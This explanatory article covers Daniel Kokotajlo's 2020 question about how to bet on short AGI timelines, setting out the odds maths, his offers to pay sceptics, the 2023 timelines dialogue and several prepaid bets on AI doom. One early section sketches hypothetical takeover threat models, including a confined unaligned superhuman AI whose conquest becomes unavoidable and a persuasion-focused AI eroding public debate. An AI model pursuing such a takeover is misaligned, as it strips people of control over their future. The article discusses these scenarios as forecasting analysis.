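# Kokotajlo's "Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?" (2020) and the problem of betting on AGI

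## Why can't someone who expects AGI soon simply bet money on it?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo posted *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* on 28 November 2020 on two online forums, LessWrong, which covers reasoning and artificial intelligence, and the Effective Altruism Forum, which covers how to do the most good with limited resources. He expected very capable AI sooner than most of his colleagues did, and he wanted to bet on it. Betting money would not work, because by the time he won, money would be almost useless to him. So he asked whether he could win public credit, conversation and other people's labour instead.

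Kokotajlo had recently joined the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. The group's review of 2020 lists him among that year's full-time research hires. He later went to OpenAI, broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He still directs that forecasting group.

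A person's *AI timelines* are their probabilities for when advanced AI will arrive. "Short" here means within roughly ten years. By advanced AI, people usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreed test for AGI. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and a fast takeoff lasts months or less. Takeoff speed matters to a bettor because winnings are useful only if there is time to spend them.

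Kokotajlo told a commenter that he had formed his short timelines mostly in the previous six months, and that a year or two earlier he would have given a median of 20 to 25 years. His method resembled that of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He began with a spread of guesses about how much computing power AGI would need, adjusted it because the amounts used so far had not produced AGI, and projected how fast the price of computing would fall. He thought the price trend was fairly safe to extend because it had held for decades and he needed only a few more years of it.

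### The point of no return

Kokotajlo was most worried about the *point of no return*, the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so, rather than the day AGI arrives. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he argued that people should plan their careers around the point of no return. A plan that takes ten years to produce results is a bad one if by then nothing can change the outcome, no matter who is formally in charge of the world.

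He gave three examples of how that day could come early. In the first, a laboratory might hold a superhuman AI in confinement without knowing how to align it, or make it pursue what its makers intend. If rivals are about to build and release their own version, and there is no time to convince them of the danger, it is already too late to prevent the AI's conquest, even though the conquest may take years. In the second, no superhuman system exists yet, but weaker AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much that politicians will not slow them down while safety research falls behind. The third requires an AI that is good only at persuasion. Public argument has become so tribal that neither governments nor AI developers will listen to a warning, or the people who would have given the warning have fallen out or lost their judgement.

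In each of these stories, the point of no return comes before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI, perhaps years before, but the stories show only that such a gap is possible. Kokotajlo allowed that influence might drain away over several years, and that this might already have begun. No public event marks the point of no return, so a bet has to be on something more visible, such as AGI itself. If the believer wins, the point of no return may have passed some time ago.

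### The question he had asked before

The November post was Kokotajlo's second attempt to find a way to bet on short timelines. In the first, "How can I bet on short timelines?", he put the chance of a point of no return by 2030 at about 50 per cent. He added that people should act as if short timelines were even more likely than they are, because they have more influence over what happens if AI comes soon. A bet on dates would reflect his probability but not this additional reason to act quickly.

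Kokotajlo wrote that any winnings he received after the point of no return would be worth approximately nothing. Being paid in advance didn't appeal to him either, since he could get the same benefit from a cheap loan. He had enough money to continue his research, and only a much larger sum would have let him do much more good. He lacked "knowledge and help", meaning a better picture of what the world would be like and what would save it, and more people working to save it.

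Kokotajlo doubted that he could buy either the knowledge of what needs doing or help with doing it. Several people had told him that a new employee does more harm than good unless that person is both very capable and committed to the same goals. Such people existed, but most of them were working on other things, and he thought this was mainly because they expected AI later than he did.

This led Kokotajlo to his first sketch of a trade. Capable people who shared his goals but had longer timelines would act for five years as though his timelines were correct, and after that he would act as though theirs were. The trade is attractive because Kokotajlo would get help while it could still make a difference, and his partners would get his help later, when it would still be useful if their timelines were right.

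Readers mostly suggested financial arrangements, including loans, shares, venture capital, charitable grants and a bet in which the sceptic pays first. Kokotajlo had already bought shares in Google, and he replied that this only got him more money, and not much of it. He asked again for a bet that would win him knowledge or help. The answer he found most useful, though hardly a bet, was a list of things worth doing if timelines are short, including learning current machine learning methods and getting into the habit of using AI tools. He opened the November post by calling himself "mildly disappointed" and then made three proposals of his own. One commenter on that post still thought he wanted money now instead of money later, and he had to repeat that he did not.

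### The odds a believer needs

His reluctance to bet money is easy to put into numbers. Call the side that expects the AI event by the stated date the believer, and the other side the sceptic. The believer gives the event probability p and stakes L dollars to win W. A dollar is worth v₁ to him if the event has happened and v₀ if it has not. Winning brings him W dollars worth v₁ each, and losing costs him L dollars worth v₀ each. He gains on average only if

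p × W × v₁ > (1 − p) × L × v₀

Dividing both sides by p × L × v₁ gives the odds he needs:

W/L > ((1 − p)/p) × (v₀/v₁)

The factor (1 − p)/p gives the ordinary fair odds, and v₀/v₁ raises them to compensate for winning money that has become less useful. If p is 50 per cent and money keeps its value, any odds better than even are good enough. If a dollar is worth a hundredth as much after the event as it would be without it, he needs odds better than 100 to 1, which means more than $10,000 against a stake of $100. As v₁ falls towards zero, the required odds grow without limit, and at zero no payout is large enough.

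| Believer's probability | Dollar keeps its value | Dollar worth a tenth | Dollar worth a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 40 to 1 | 400 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |

Someone who is 99 per cent sure of AGI, but thinks a dollar will be worth only a cent after it arrives, should turn down an even-money bet on it, though the decision is close.

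A sceptic who gives the event a 5 per cent chance, and who expects money to remain as useful as it is now, will offer odds of at most 19 to 1. One who gives it 1 per cent will offer at most 99 to 1. The believer at 50 per cent requires 100 to 1, so even these two cannot agree on a bet, although they disagree about as strongly as people ever do on this subject.

If the sceptic also thinks that AGI would make money nearly worthless, they can promise enormous sums. The surcharge then cancels out, and some odds will suit both sides whenever the believer's probability is higher. With the same hundredfold discount, a sceptic who puts the probability at 5 per cent could offer up to 1,900 to 1. But they would need to have $190,000 ready against a stake of $100, and neither side expects to care about that money when it is paid. If v₁ is zero for the believer, a larger payout makes no difference.

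### Reading beliefs from bets

Statisticians knew of this difficulty long before anyone tried to bet on AGI. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti worked out how to infer people's probabilities from the bets, promissory notes or scoring schemes they accept. The inference could fail because people do not value each extra dollar equally, so he kept the stakes small, an approach he called the "hypothesis of rigidity". *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* (Kadane and Winkler, 1987) showed that small stakes are not enough, because the person's fortune apart from the bet must also be independent of the event.

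AGI breaks that condition even without a catastrophe. Economists often assume that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that a dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich. If AGI would make the believer a hundred times richer, a dollar would then be worth a hundredth as much to them, and the believer at 50 per cent again needs odds of 100 to 1.

Kadane and Winkler went further in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in a 1999 book by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld). They compared lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes as ways to elicit an expert's probability. If each extra dollar is worth the same to the expert, all three methods recover the true probability. If not, but the expert has no other stake in the event, lotteries still work, while scoring rules and notes work only in the limit as the payoffs shrink to zero. If the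 value of an extra dollar varies and the expert also has an outside stake, all three can give a wrong answer.

Kokotajlo's case is worse, because for him the usefulness of a dollar depends on whether AGI arrives. The distortion would remain even if, within each outcome, he valued every extra dollar equally. Suppose someone offers him a choice between a prize if AGI arrives by 2030 and a random draw with a known chance of the same prize on the same day. The first option pays only if AGI arrives, when he has little use for the money, while the draw can pay whether or not it arrives. With p at 50 per cent and the hundredfold discount, he is indifferent when the chance in the draw is about 1 per cent. An observer who took that figure as his probability of AGI would wrongly conclude that he thinks AGI very unlikely.

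So refusing a bet does not necessarily show a lack of belief. The refusal depends on both p and v₁/v₀, and an onlooker cannot separate them without asking about both. But a person who talks about short timelines without much conviction can decline every bet on the same grounds, and an onlooker could not tell that person apart from Kokotajlo.

### Would wealth really stop mattering?

Everything above depends on v₁, and not everyone accepts that it is close to zero. A commenter on the November post suggested betting percentages of net worth, counting influence, matter, energy and regions of space as well as money. The sceptic might hand over 1 per cent if the event happens, and the believer 2 per cent if it does not. The commenter thought it quite unlikely that such things would stop mattering entirely after the event. Betting percentages solves part of the problem, because if AGI multiplies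 everyone's wealth by the same factor, the payment grows by that factor too. For the person with logarithmic utility, the surcharge then disappears.

Winning money is no use in worlds where ownership no longer matters. Educating Silicon's *Investing for the Singularity* (2024) distinguishes three cases for investors. Returns are irrelevant if an unaligned AI causes human extinction, or if a wholly benevolent AI shares its surplus with all of humanity. Wealth matters in the middle case, where property rights and markets survive. Suppose a believer gives that middle case a one in five chance if AGI arrives, and expects a dollar there to be as useful as it is today. Then the expected value of a dollar to him after AGI (v₁) is a fifth of its value without AGI (v₀). If he puts the probability of AGI (p) at 50 per cent, he needs odds of only 5 to 1, which a sceptic who puts it at 5 per cent should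 be glad to offer. A money bet can therefore make sense for a believer who wants to be comfortable or powerful after AGI.

Kokotajlo told the commenter that he did not think influence would still be useful in the required sense. In any case, he said, he was trying to make the singularity (the transition to superhuman AI) go well and cared relatively little how much influence he had afterwards. He added that if the commenter wanted to give him influence now in return for influence later, perhaps they had a deal.

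Given that aim, v₁ is near zero almost by the definition of the point of no return. Once efforts to reduce AI risk have lost most of their effect, so has money spent on them, even if property rights survive. A better objection is that the event named in the bet might come while there is still something to be done. In a later argument over a bet on superintelligence, one party compared the period just after its arrival to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when there were still good opportunities to reduce the expected damage. The other replied that most of the important decisions would be over by then, so money would do less good, though not none. That claim is easier to defend than Kokotajlo's "approximately zero", and it still makes betting difficult. If money became a tenth as useful, someone who gave the event a 50 per cent chance would need odds of 10 to 1 to break even.

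Kokotajlo's timelines have since become even shorter. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

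## What did Kokotajlo offer instead, and how did people reply?

Each of Kokotajlo's three proposals would give him something he could use before the point of no return. He would pay someone with longer timelines to admit later that he had been right, pay them to talk with him, or trade working hours with them. Buying an admission or a conversation is closer to a purchase than a bet, because he pays up front and never gets the money back, whoever turns out to be right. Only the trade in working hours requires him to give more if AGI comes late.

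### Paying for an admission

Posting as kokotajlod on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo offered to give a sceptic $X straight away. If the sceptic later moved a long way towards his view, they would have to say publicly that he had been right and give him a platform. He hoped to use some of their credibility and audience to persuade other people.

The sceptic owes the admission as soon as they change their mind, which could happen years before AGI arrives. In a fast takeoff, though, the sceptic may not do so until the last few months, which would leave little time to use a platform. Even in a slow takeoff, the admission could come after the point of no return.

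Kokotajlo named a different flaw. The sceptic decides whether he is probably right, but the deal gives them a reason to decide that he isn't, and they keep the $X either way.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with longer timelines, said he would accept the offer, but that if he came round to Kokotajlo's view he would probably say so without being paid. He would also credit Kokotajlo with getting there earlier, provided Kokotajlo had been right for the right reasons. Kokotajlo conceded that the payment matters only for people who would honour the deal but would not make the admission unpaid, whom he called "perhaps a narrow band of people".

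### Settling a bet before anyone knows the answer

A fixed procedure could make it harder for the sceptic to avoid conceding. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu described one in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), a page of brief posts on LessWrong. He meant it for any long-term question on which two people disagree but cannot find a short-term prediction to bet on. It works like this:

1. The two people bet on the long-term claim at agreed odds.
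2. After five years, each privately reports their current odds to a trusted intermediary, who announces both reports at the same time.
3. Either person can then end the bet. The payment depends on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the original odds, and it goes to the person whose side the average has moved towards.
4. Each must accept further bets at odds based on their own report, which makes a false report expensive. These bets have to be fairly large compared with the original one.
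5. If the bet continues, they repeat the process every five years until they settle or the answer is known.

Suppose two people bet on AGI by 2040 at 30 per cent, and the believer will receive $1,000 if it happens. Five years later, the believer reports 70 per cent and the sceptic 40 per cent. The average is 55 per cent, 25 points above the original odds, so the sceptic pays $250. The believer gets the money while it is still useful, along with a dated record of the sceptic's new probability, which is close to the admission Kokotajlo wanted to buy.

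A commenter called Dagon thought any scheme relying on "true odds", rather than the odds people actually bet at, would fail. Each bettor usually thinks the other is weighing the evidence badly, and Dagon saw no reason why either should get closer to the truth about a claim that nobody can test for years. Dagon advised bettors to find nearer-term events on which their views of the world differ, and to bet on those.

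Michael St. Jules also replied to Kokotajlo's post, pointing out that one side could owe the other money even if nobody had changed their mind. In the example above, suppose the believer's real probability was 80 per cent all along and the sceptic's was 25 per cent. If both report honestly after five years, the average is 52.5 per cent and the sceptic owes $225. Besiroglu answered that in any bet the person who gets the better odds expects to gain more. St. Jules agreed but said the payments would then be little guide to where opinion was heading. This matters more to someone who wants public credit than to someone who wants the money, because onlookers would take the $225 as a sign that the sceptic had changed their mind.

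The compulsory follow-up bets protect a believer in Kokotajlo's position less well than they protect a sceptic. Suppose the sceptic now thinks AGI is 40 per cent likely but reports 1 per cent to avoid paying. The believer can demand a new bet at 99 to 1, but he has no reason to if he thinks AGI is 50 per cent likely and values money after AGI at a hundredth of what it is worth before. If the believer exaggerates his probability, the sceptic can demand a bet that pays out when AGI has not arrived and money still matters.

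Besiroglu agreed with St. Jules that each bettor should have to accept bets on either side of the question. Years later, Kokotajlo asked whether anyone could demand the follow-up bets. Besiroglu said he had meant only the original opponent, since taking bets from the whole public would be "quite the commitment". In 2022, Besiroglu helped offer the procedure alongside a public bet on AI benchmarks.

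### Paying for a conversation

Kokotajlo next offered to pay a sceptic $X for a recorded two-hour conversation about timelines, in which each side would explain its reasons and answer the other's. He would also receive a coupon for another two hours. He wanted the sceptic to update sooner than they otherwise would, perhaps during the first conversation, and he thought he might learn something that lengthened his own timelines. He worried that, depending on the sceptic's personality, a conversation they were paid to attend might not change their mind. As a variant, he suggested a public debate in which each side would try to persuade the audience.

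Shah said he would probably refuse unless X was quite high, because he did not expect either of them to adopt the other's position. When asked for a price, he said he would charge $1,000 an hour for something with no impact, so the two conversations would cost at most $4,000. The price might be twice that during the next month or two, when he was overcommitted. After that he would probably talk for free, since he thought people working on AI safety should at least understand one another's positions.

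Kokotajlo was willing to consider $4,000, especially if he could count it towards his donations for the year, and asked whether Shah would give the money away. Shah would not commit to that. They agreed that at least one of them would probably update slightly. But in Shah's experience, people who say they have updated after a discussion rarely behave differently. His own views changed over the course of a year, which he attributed more to reading than to talking.

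Neel Nanda, who was sceptical of short timelines but felt too confused to hold a confident view, offered to let Kokotajlo try to convince him. He expected to enjoy the call and did not want to be paid. Kokotajlo accepted and said he would send a private message. He also invited St. Jules, who wanted to read Kokotajlo's reasoning first and suggested that a written post would start a more useful public discussion. There is no public sign that any of these conversations took place, so these offers are not evidence of whether paying for a conversation works.

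### The dialogue of 2023

The nearest thing to a test came in late 2023, when LessWrong's Oliver Habryka brought Kokotajlo together with Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. Their three-hour written dialogue, *AI Timelines*, started from their median estimates of how long it would be before AI could do 99 per cent of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo said four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

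Cotra thought Kokotajlo's scenario was plausible but left too little time for making new systems work in practice. Kokotajlo replied that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend, and that correcting for this should add a few years at most. Erdil gave only a 50 per cent chance that models based on computing power captured most of what mattered. If they did not, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait. He said he would move substantially towards Kokotajlo's view if an AI trained on some kinds of video game could learn an entirely new kind in about an hour.

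Kokotajlo then sketched a six-stage path to superintelligence by late 2026. He meant it as a thought experiment, and it was somewhat faster than his actual median. He asked what probability each of them would give to AGI by 2027 if they saw each stage happen.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the dialogue | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model can use a keyboard and mouse | 50% | 28% | 6% |
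| 2. It becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model plays some new games decently at once | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat AI as a co-worker and lab researchers are twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does almost all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI arrives | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both sceptics later moved towards Kokotajlo's view. Cotra's timelines became substantially shorter, mainly because AI agents had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. Erdil shortened his median estimate for automating remote jobs from 40 years to 30, and said that the growth in AI companies' revenue had particularly impressed him. Both attributed the change to later events, not to anything Kokotajlo had said, much as Shah would have predicted. Kokotajlo and others repeated the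 exercise several times. Participants found writing out their own median scenario more useful than discussing it, so later rounds focused mostly on writing.

In 2026 Kokotajlo revisited the table and judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, a few months late, except that models still could not learn continuously. Another commenter pointed out that all three forecasters now seemed to give AGI a lower probability than they had said they would at that stage. Erdil replied that he did not see a 30 per cent chance of superintelligent AGI within the next few years, so he must have imagined something more impressive when he gave that figure. He had warned during the dialogue that the stages were too vague to judge, and promising in advance to update by a certain amount had not settled how much he should update. He also said that his forecasts of progress had been "consistently too bearish",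 the kind of admission Kokotajlo had once offered to pay for.

### The agreement with Erdil

After the dialogue, Kokotajlo and Erdil had dinner and found a more specific test. Kokotajlo had many ideas for machine learning experiments, including tests for dangerous abilities and for whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. But he is a philosopher by training and does not write code, so he would need engineers to run them. The test was whether AI assistants could replace those engineers by writing and debugging the code while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, while Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15.

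Erdil will update towards Kokotajlo's position if it happens within four years, and Kokotajlo will update towards Erdil's if it does not. Erdil confirmed that this summary was accurate. The bet involves no money, so the value of a dollar after AGI does not matter. The event should also come well before superintelligence, which would leave some time to act on the result. But they did not say how far the loser must update, and they named no arbiter. Kokotajlo, one of the two parties, would have to judge whether the AI could carry out "most of these ideas".

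The four years end in late 2027 at the earliest, and neither man appears to have declared the matter settled. Evidence from 2026 favours Kokotajlo. In February the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos as saying he could now get a first answer to a research question with almost no human effort, using only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a few days of computing time. Previously he would have made a clumsy attempt himself or asked a student. But Papailiopoulos is an expert who can spot a faulty experiment, so his experience does not show that a non-programmer could do the same.

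Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing software engineering jobs that would take people months or years. The results of these jobs are easy to check, unlike those of many experiments. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid 2028 for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The group's timelines became slightly shorter again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The dinner test sets a much lower bar than full automation of a laboratory's programming, so an assistant that can build one philosopher's experiments should arrive earlier than such an AI, and may already exist.

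### Trading working hours

Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal was a more precise version of a trade he had sketched in his earlier question. For five years, the partner would spend x per cent of their working hours on projects Kokotajlo chose, perhaps within limits such as personal fit. After that, Kokotajlo would spend x per cent of his working hours on projects the partner chose, for the rest of his life. He suspected this was too much to ask unless he and the partner already got on and respected each other's work.

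In hours, the terms favor the partner. If x is 20, the partner gives one work-year over the first five years. Kokotajlo then gives back one work-year every five years. He has returned as much time as he received ten years after the start, and he has given five work-years after 25 years of giving time back. A partner who is confident that their research will still matter in 2045 should be pleased with these terms.

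Shah objected that hours spent on someone else's priorities are worth far less. He was very pessimistic about his ability to do research that his own view of the arguments did not make exciting to him. His 50 per cent confidence interval was that he would have 10 to 100 times less impact, even if the person choosing the projects shared his timelines but not his research priorities. He was also pessimistic about Kokotajlo's ability to work on topics that Shah chose, but gave no figure.

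Applying the same loss to both sides ruins the trade. The partner gives up a year of their own best work, and Kokotajlo receives work worth a hundredth to a tenth of a year to him. His five work-years in return are worth a twentieth to half of a year to the partner. To repay the partner fully, he would have to work for them one day a week for 50 years at a tenfold loss, or 500 years at a hundredfold loss. Kokotajlo accepted this criticism and a similar one on LessWrong.

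The trade could still work between people who agree about which research is valuable and disagree only about when AGI will arrive. Such pairs are probably rare, because a person's timelines affect which projects seem worth doing. Even a well-matched pair would have trouble enforcing the deal. The partner works first and then depends on a promise lasting decades, and in that time Kokotajlo might change careers, fall ill or stop believing in the projects. Courts are generally reluctant to order people to do work they promised, and no contract can ensure that someone thinks hard about a question they consider pointless.

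### Trust, precise odds and paying other people

A LessWrong commenter thought that all three proposals had problems of trust, and that it would be hard to work out what each side's contribution was worth because that would depend heavily on the particular partner and their beliefs. The commenter asked Kokotajlo exactly which timeline he was betting on, and which one would make somebody indifferent to the offer. He replied with a graph comparing his probabilities with those he thought most people held, and hoped to find deals that appealed to both sides even if they had to judge them by intuition. Intuition is a poor basis for promising a fifth of one's working life, though it may be good enough for a conversation that either person can leave after two hours.

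St. Jules suggested that Kokotajlo pay people to change jobs instead of looking for sceptics to bet with. If the salary was high enough, people undecided between AI safety and other causes, or between short and long timelines, could work on short-timeline projects and donate part of their pay to whatever else they thought might matter more. Others, such as graduates in related subjects, might find the work interesting but worry about the pay. St. Jules had worked in deep learning to earn money for animal welfare charities, though he thought the salary he would need to switch was probably too high. Kokotajlo preferred partners who already shared most of his worldview, because they were more likely to take up the work he thought most valuable.

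Salaries like these would cost far more than $4,000. St. Jules mentioned taking out loans to pay them but thought the idea "sounds pretty crazy". Another commenter, Linch, suggested that Kokotajlo borrow against his future income. If banks would not take the risk of default, other effective altruists might.

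## Does paying the believer in advance solve the problem?

In a *prepaid bet*, the sceptic pays the believer upfront, and the believer repays a larger sum later if the event has not happened. The believer can spend this money while it is still useful and never has to collect anything after AGI.

### Three prepaid bets

The best-known bet of this kind is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human aims has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then. Money doubles in 13 years at about 5.5 per cent interest a year above inflation, so Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

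Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. He wanted someone with Caplan's record to bet on human survival. He warned readers that the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view about AI.

Vasco Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024) describes a far larger bet. Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 plus inflation to Grilo, or an organisation he names, in January 2028. Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and would probably mean doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year and wanted more money for animal welfare charities.

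Colbourn then accepted Caplan's old terms as well. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reported paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500 plus inflation if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan pointed out that he would now double his money in less than four years, although AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

| Bet | Believer receives | Believer repays, plus inflation | Repayment due | Real interest per year |
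|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | about 5.5% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | January 2028 | about 21% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | about 20% |

### Why not take out a loan?

In a comment on Caplan's first announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from an ordinary loan, since the end of the world would also cancel his mortgage. Kokotajlo raised the same objection in 2020, when a commenter suggested that he take $100 and return $1,000 in 2035. He replied that a low-interest loan would give him the same $100 and he would repay something like $130. Over 15 years, the commenter's terms amount to 16.6 per cent annual interest, compared with 1.8 per cent for the loan.

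Suppose the sceptic pays X now and receives Y after T years if the event has not happened. The sceptic gives the event probability s and could earn a return of r a year elsewhere. The bet beats that return only if

(1 − s) × Y > X × (1 + r)^T

The believer could instead borrow X at a yearly rate of i and owe X × (1 + i)^T. In either case he has X to spend now, and in either case he hardly cares about the debt if AGI arrives. He should therefore choose whichever repayment is smaller. Both sides do better than they would without the bet only if

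(1 + r)^T / (1 − s) < Y/X < (1 + i)^T

The believer's own probability of AGI affects whether he should want the money on these terms at all, but not whether he should get it from a sceptic or a bank.

If a sceptic pays the believer X = $10,000 in advance, could earn 5 per cent a year on that money and gives the event a 5 per cent chance, the sceptic needs about $12,800 back after four years. A believer who borrowed the same sum from a bank at 10 per cent would repay about $14,640, so any repayment between those two figures suits both of them. At 5 per cent the believer would repay the bank about $12,155, which is less than the sceptic would accept. A bank that has never considered AGI does not charge for the chance that AGI will make repayment worthless, but the sceptic does, so the bet helps only a believer who cannot borrow at about 6.4 per cent or less.

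Grilo gave much the same answer in January 2025, in the comments below Kokotajlo's 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Erdil. He had offered an even bet of €10,000 on whether superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo objected that he would be exchanging money before AGI for money after it. He said Grilo could pay him $10,000 now and get $20,000 back in 2028 if there was no AGI, but asked why he wouldn't just take out a loan instead. Grilo suggested choosing terms on which Kokotajlo expected to lose nothing, whereas a loan would cost him interest. Kokotajlo replied that he expected to gain from loans, because he did not expect to have to pay them back.

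Grilo then worked out the latest repayment date he could accept for a doubling of his money. He assumed a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 5 per cent return on his investments, so he needed

0.9 × 20,000 = 10,000 × 1.05^T

which gives T = 12 years. At that length the bet would cost Kokotajlo about 6 per cent a year, which might compete with a bank. But if each euro Grilo donated also did 5 per cent less good every year, he could wait only six years, which raises the cost to 12 per cent. He also expected shares to grow faster than they had in the past, so he wanted repayment by roughly 2028. That would have cost Kokotajlo about 19 per cent a year, and Grilo conceded that a loan would be better.

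Kokotajlo had nevertheless made several prepaid bets, totalling about $1,000 as he remembered it, with repayments due in 2027 and 2030. He said this had not been rational and that he had done it only to prove he was serious. In one of them, he received $1,000 and must repay $1,100 plus inflation in 2030 if there is no AGI. That is between 1 and 2 per cent a year above inflation, cheaper than most loans a private person can get, so that bet at least was not a bad one for him. The terms make sense for the sceptic only if the sceptic also wanted something other than profit, because $1,000 invested at 5 per cent would be worth more than $1,100 after two years.

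### Can the sceptic count on being repaid?

Prepayment leaves the sceptic with all the *counterparty risk*, the risk that the other side cannot or will not pay. In the four-year example, a one in eight chance of default raises the repayment the sceptic needs from $12,800 to about $14,620, almost exactly what the 10 per cent loan costs. Grilo allowed for this risk. Over the term of the bet, his €10,000 would have grown by a factor of 1.20 in shares, while full repayment would double it, so he needed only a 60 per cent chance of being paid in full. The risk of default is one reason a sceptic might insist on 21 per cent, but it means an honest believer pays extra because others might not be honest.

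The belief itself may also give the believer a reason to default. A commenter called Sasha told Colbourn that anyone who thought the world would probably end within four years should spend the money. If they were right, the damage to their reputation would last only a few years, and if the money might help to prevent extinction, even an altruist would have reason to spend it. Sasha therefore doubted that anyone could sensibly accept such a bet in good faith. Colbourn replied that he put the chance of doom at about 60 per cent, and that people who abuse common trust for short-term gain were a large part of why the danger existed. He said he valued his public reputation more than the sums involved.

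Locking up the repayment in advance would reassure the sceptic but defeat the purpose of the bet, because a believer who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend than before. One commenter told Colbourn that he would do better to give his own money to PauseAI immediately. Colbourn answered that he meant to keep about half of his wealth for the long term anyway, since he saw roughly even odds of surviving the next five years. He also expected his start-up shares and cryptocurrency to more than double in value if the world survived. Someone with such assets can use the bet to raise cash without selling them, but a loan secured on the same assets would do that too.

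Zach Stein-Perlman estimated that Colbourn would owe about €15,000 on such a loan after four years, and called the bet a bad one for him. Colbourn had no stable income and could not borrow from banks. He could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10 per cent a year, and he feared that the rate could rise above 15 per cent. Even at 15 per cent, he would have owed roughly €16,700 by January 2028, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet. Several readers offered to take Grilo's side, one for up to six figures, which suggests that Colbourn could have found better terms.

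He was willing to bet up to $250,000 but could not find a good way to guarantee payment. He considered pledging his house, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably would not enforce the contract. Escrow would require a trustworthy agent and tie up the money. A cryptocurrency smart contract would require collateral worth far more than the debt, in case prices crashed.

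People still make large bets without solving this problem. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, agreed in August 2026, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen commit to paying $60,000 in total if US output per person does not grow by 15 per cent within a year by the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho will owe $240,000 if it does. Nobody pays in advance or deposits anything, and the terms describe the bet as an "honor commitment backed by reputation". Reputation is easier to rely on when all five bettors are named and expect their reputations to still matter to them in 2034.

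### Losing money to prove a point

Colbourn wanted the bet mainly for publicity. He wanted to back his views with money, and hoped the bet would lead at least one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. He thought a small bet would attract little notice, since Yudkowsky had already made one. He would have preferred an opponent who dismissed AI risk altogether, because a bet against someone from his own community was less striking.

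A commenter on Grilo's post thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a plain statement of belief when the bettor expects to lose money and hopes to make up the loss in publicity, because this makes it harder for other people to tell what any bet reveals. Colbourn denied that he expected a loss. He put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%, and he thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more to him than €20,000 in 2028.

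Both may be right. A 50 per cent chance of owing €20,000 has an expected cost of €10,000, so the bet roughly breaks even for him compared with doing nothing. If the world survives, it costs him nearly €6,000 more than a 10 per cent loan would, before inflation. That extra cost makes his conviction easier to believe, but an onlooker cannot infer his probability from it, because his decision to bet also depends on how much he values publicity and what he expects PauseAI to achieve. A reader of the 2017 bet made the opposite complaint, that $100 was too little to prove anything.

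Caplan applied a broader test of sincerity in 2026, when he wrote that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that people who took their own pessimism seriously obviously would. Kokotajlo does a modest version of this. He told Grilo that his family had put off repaying its student loans and that he had bought a car on credit with the longest repayment period available, although he had the cash. He would have taken a cheap $10,000 loan if someone had handed it to him, but he had never seriously looked into borrowing more because he found it off-putting.

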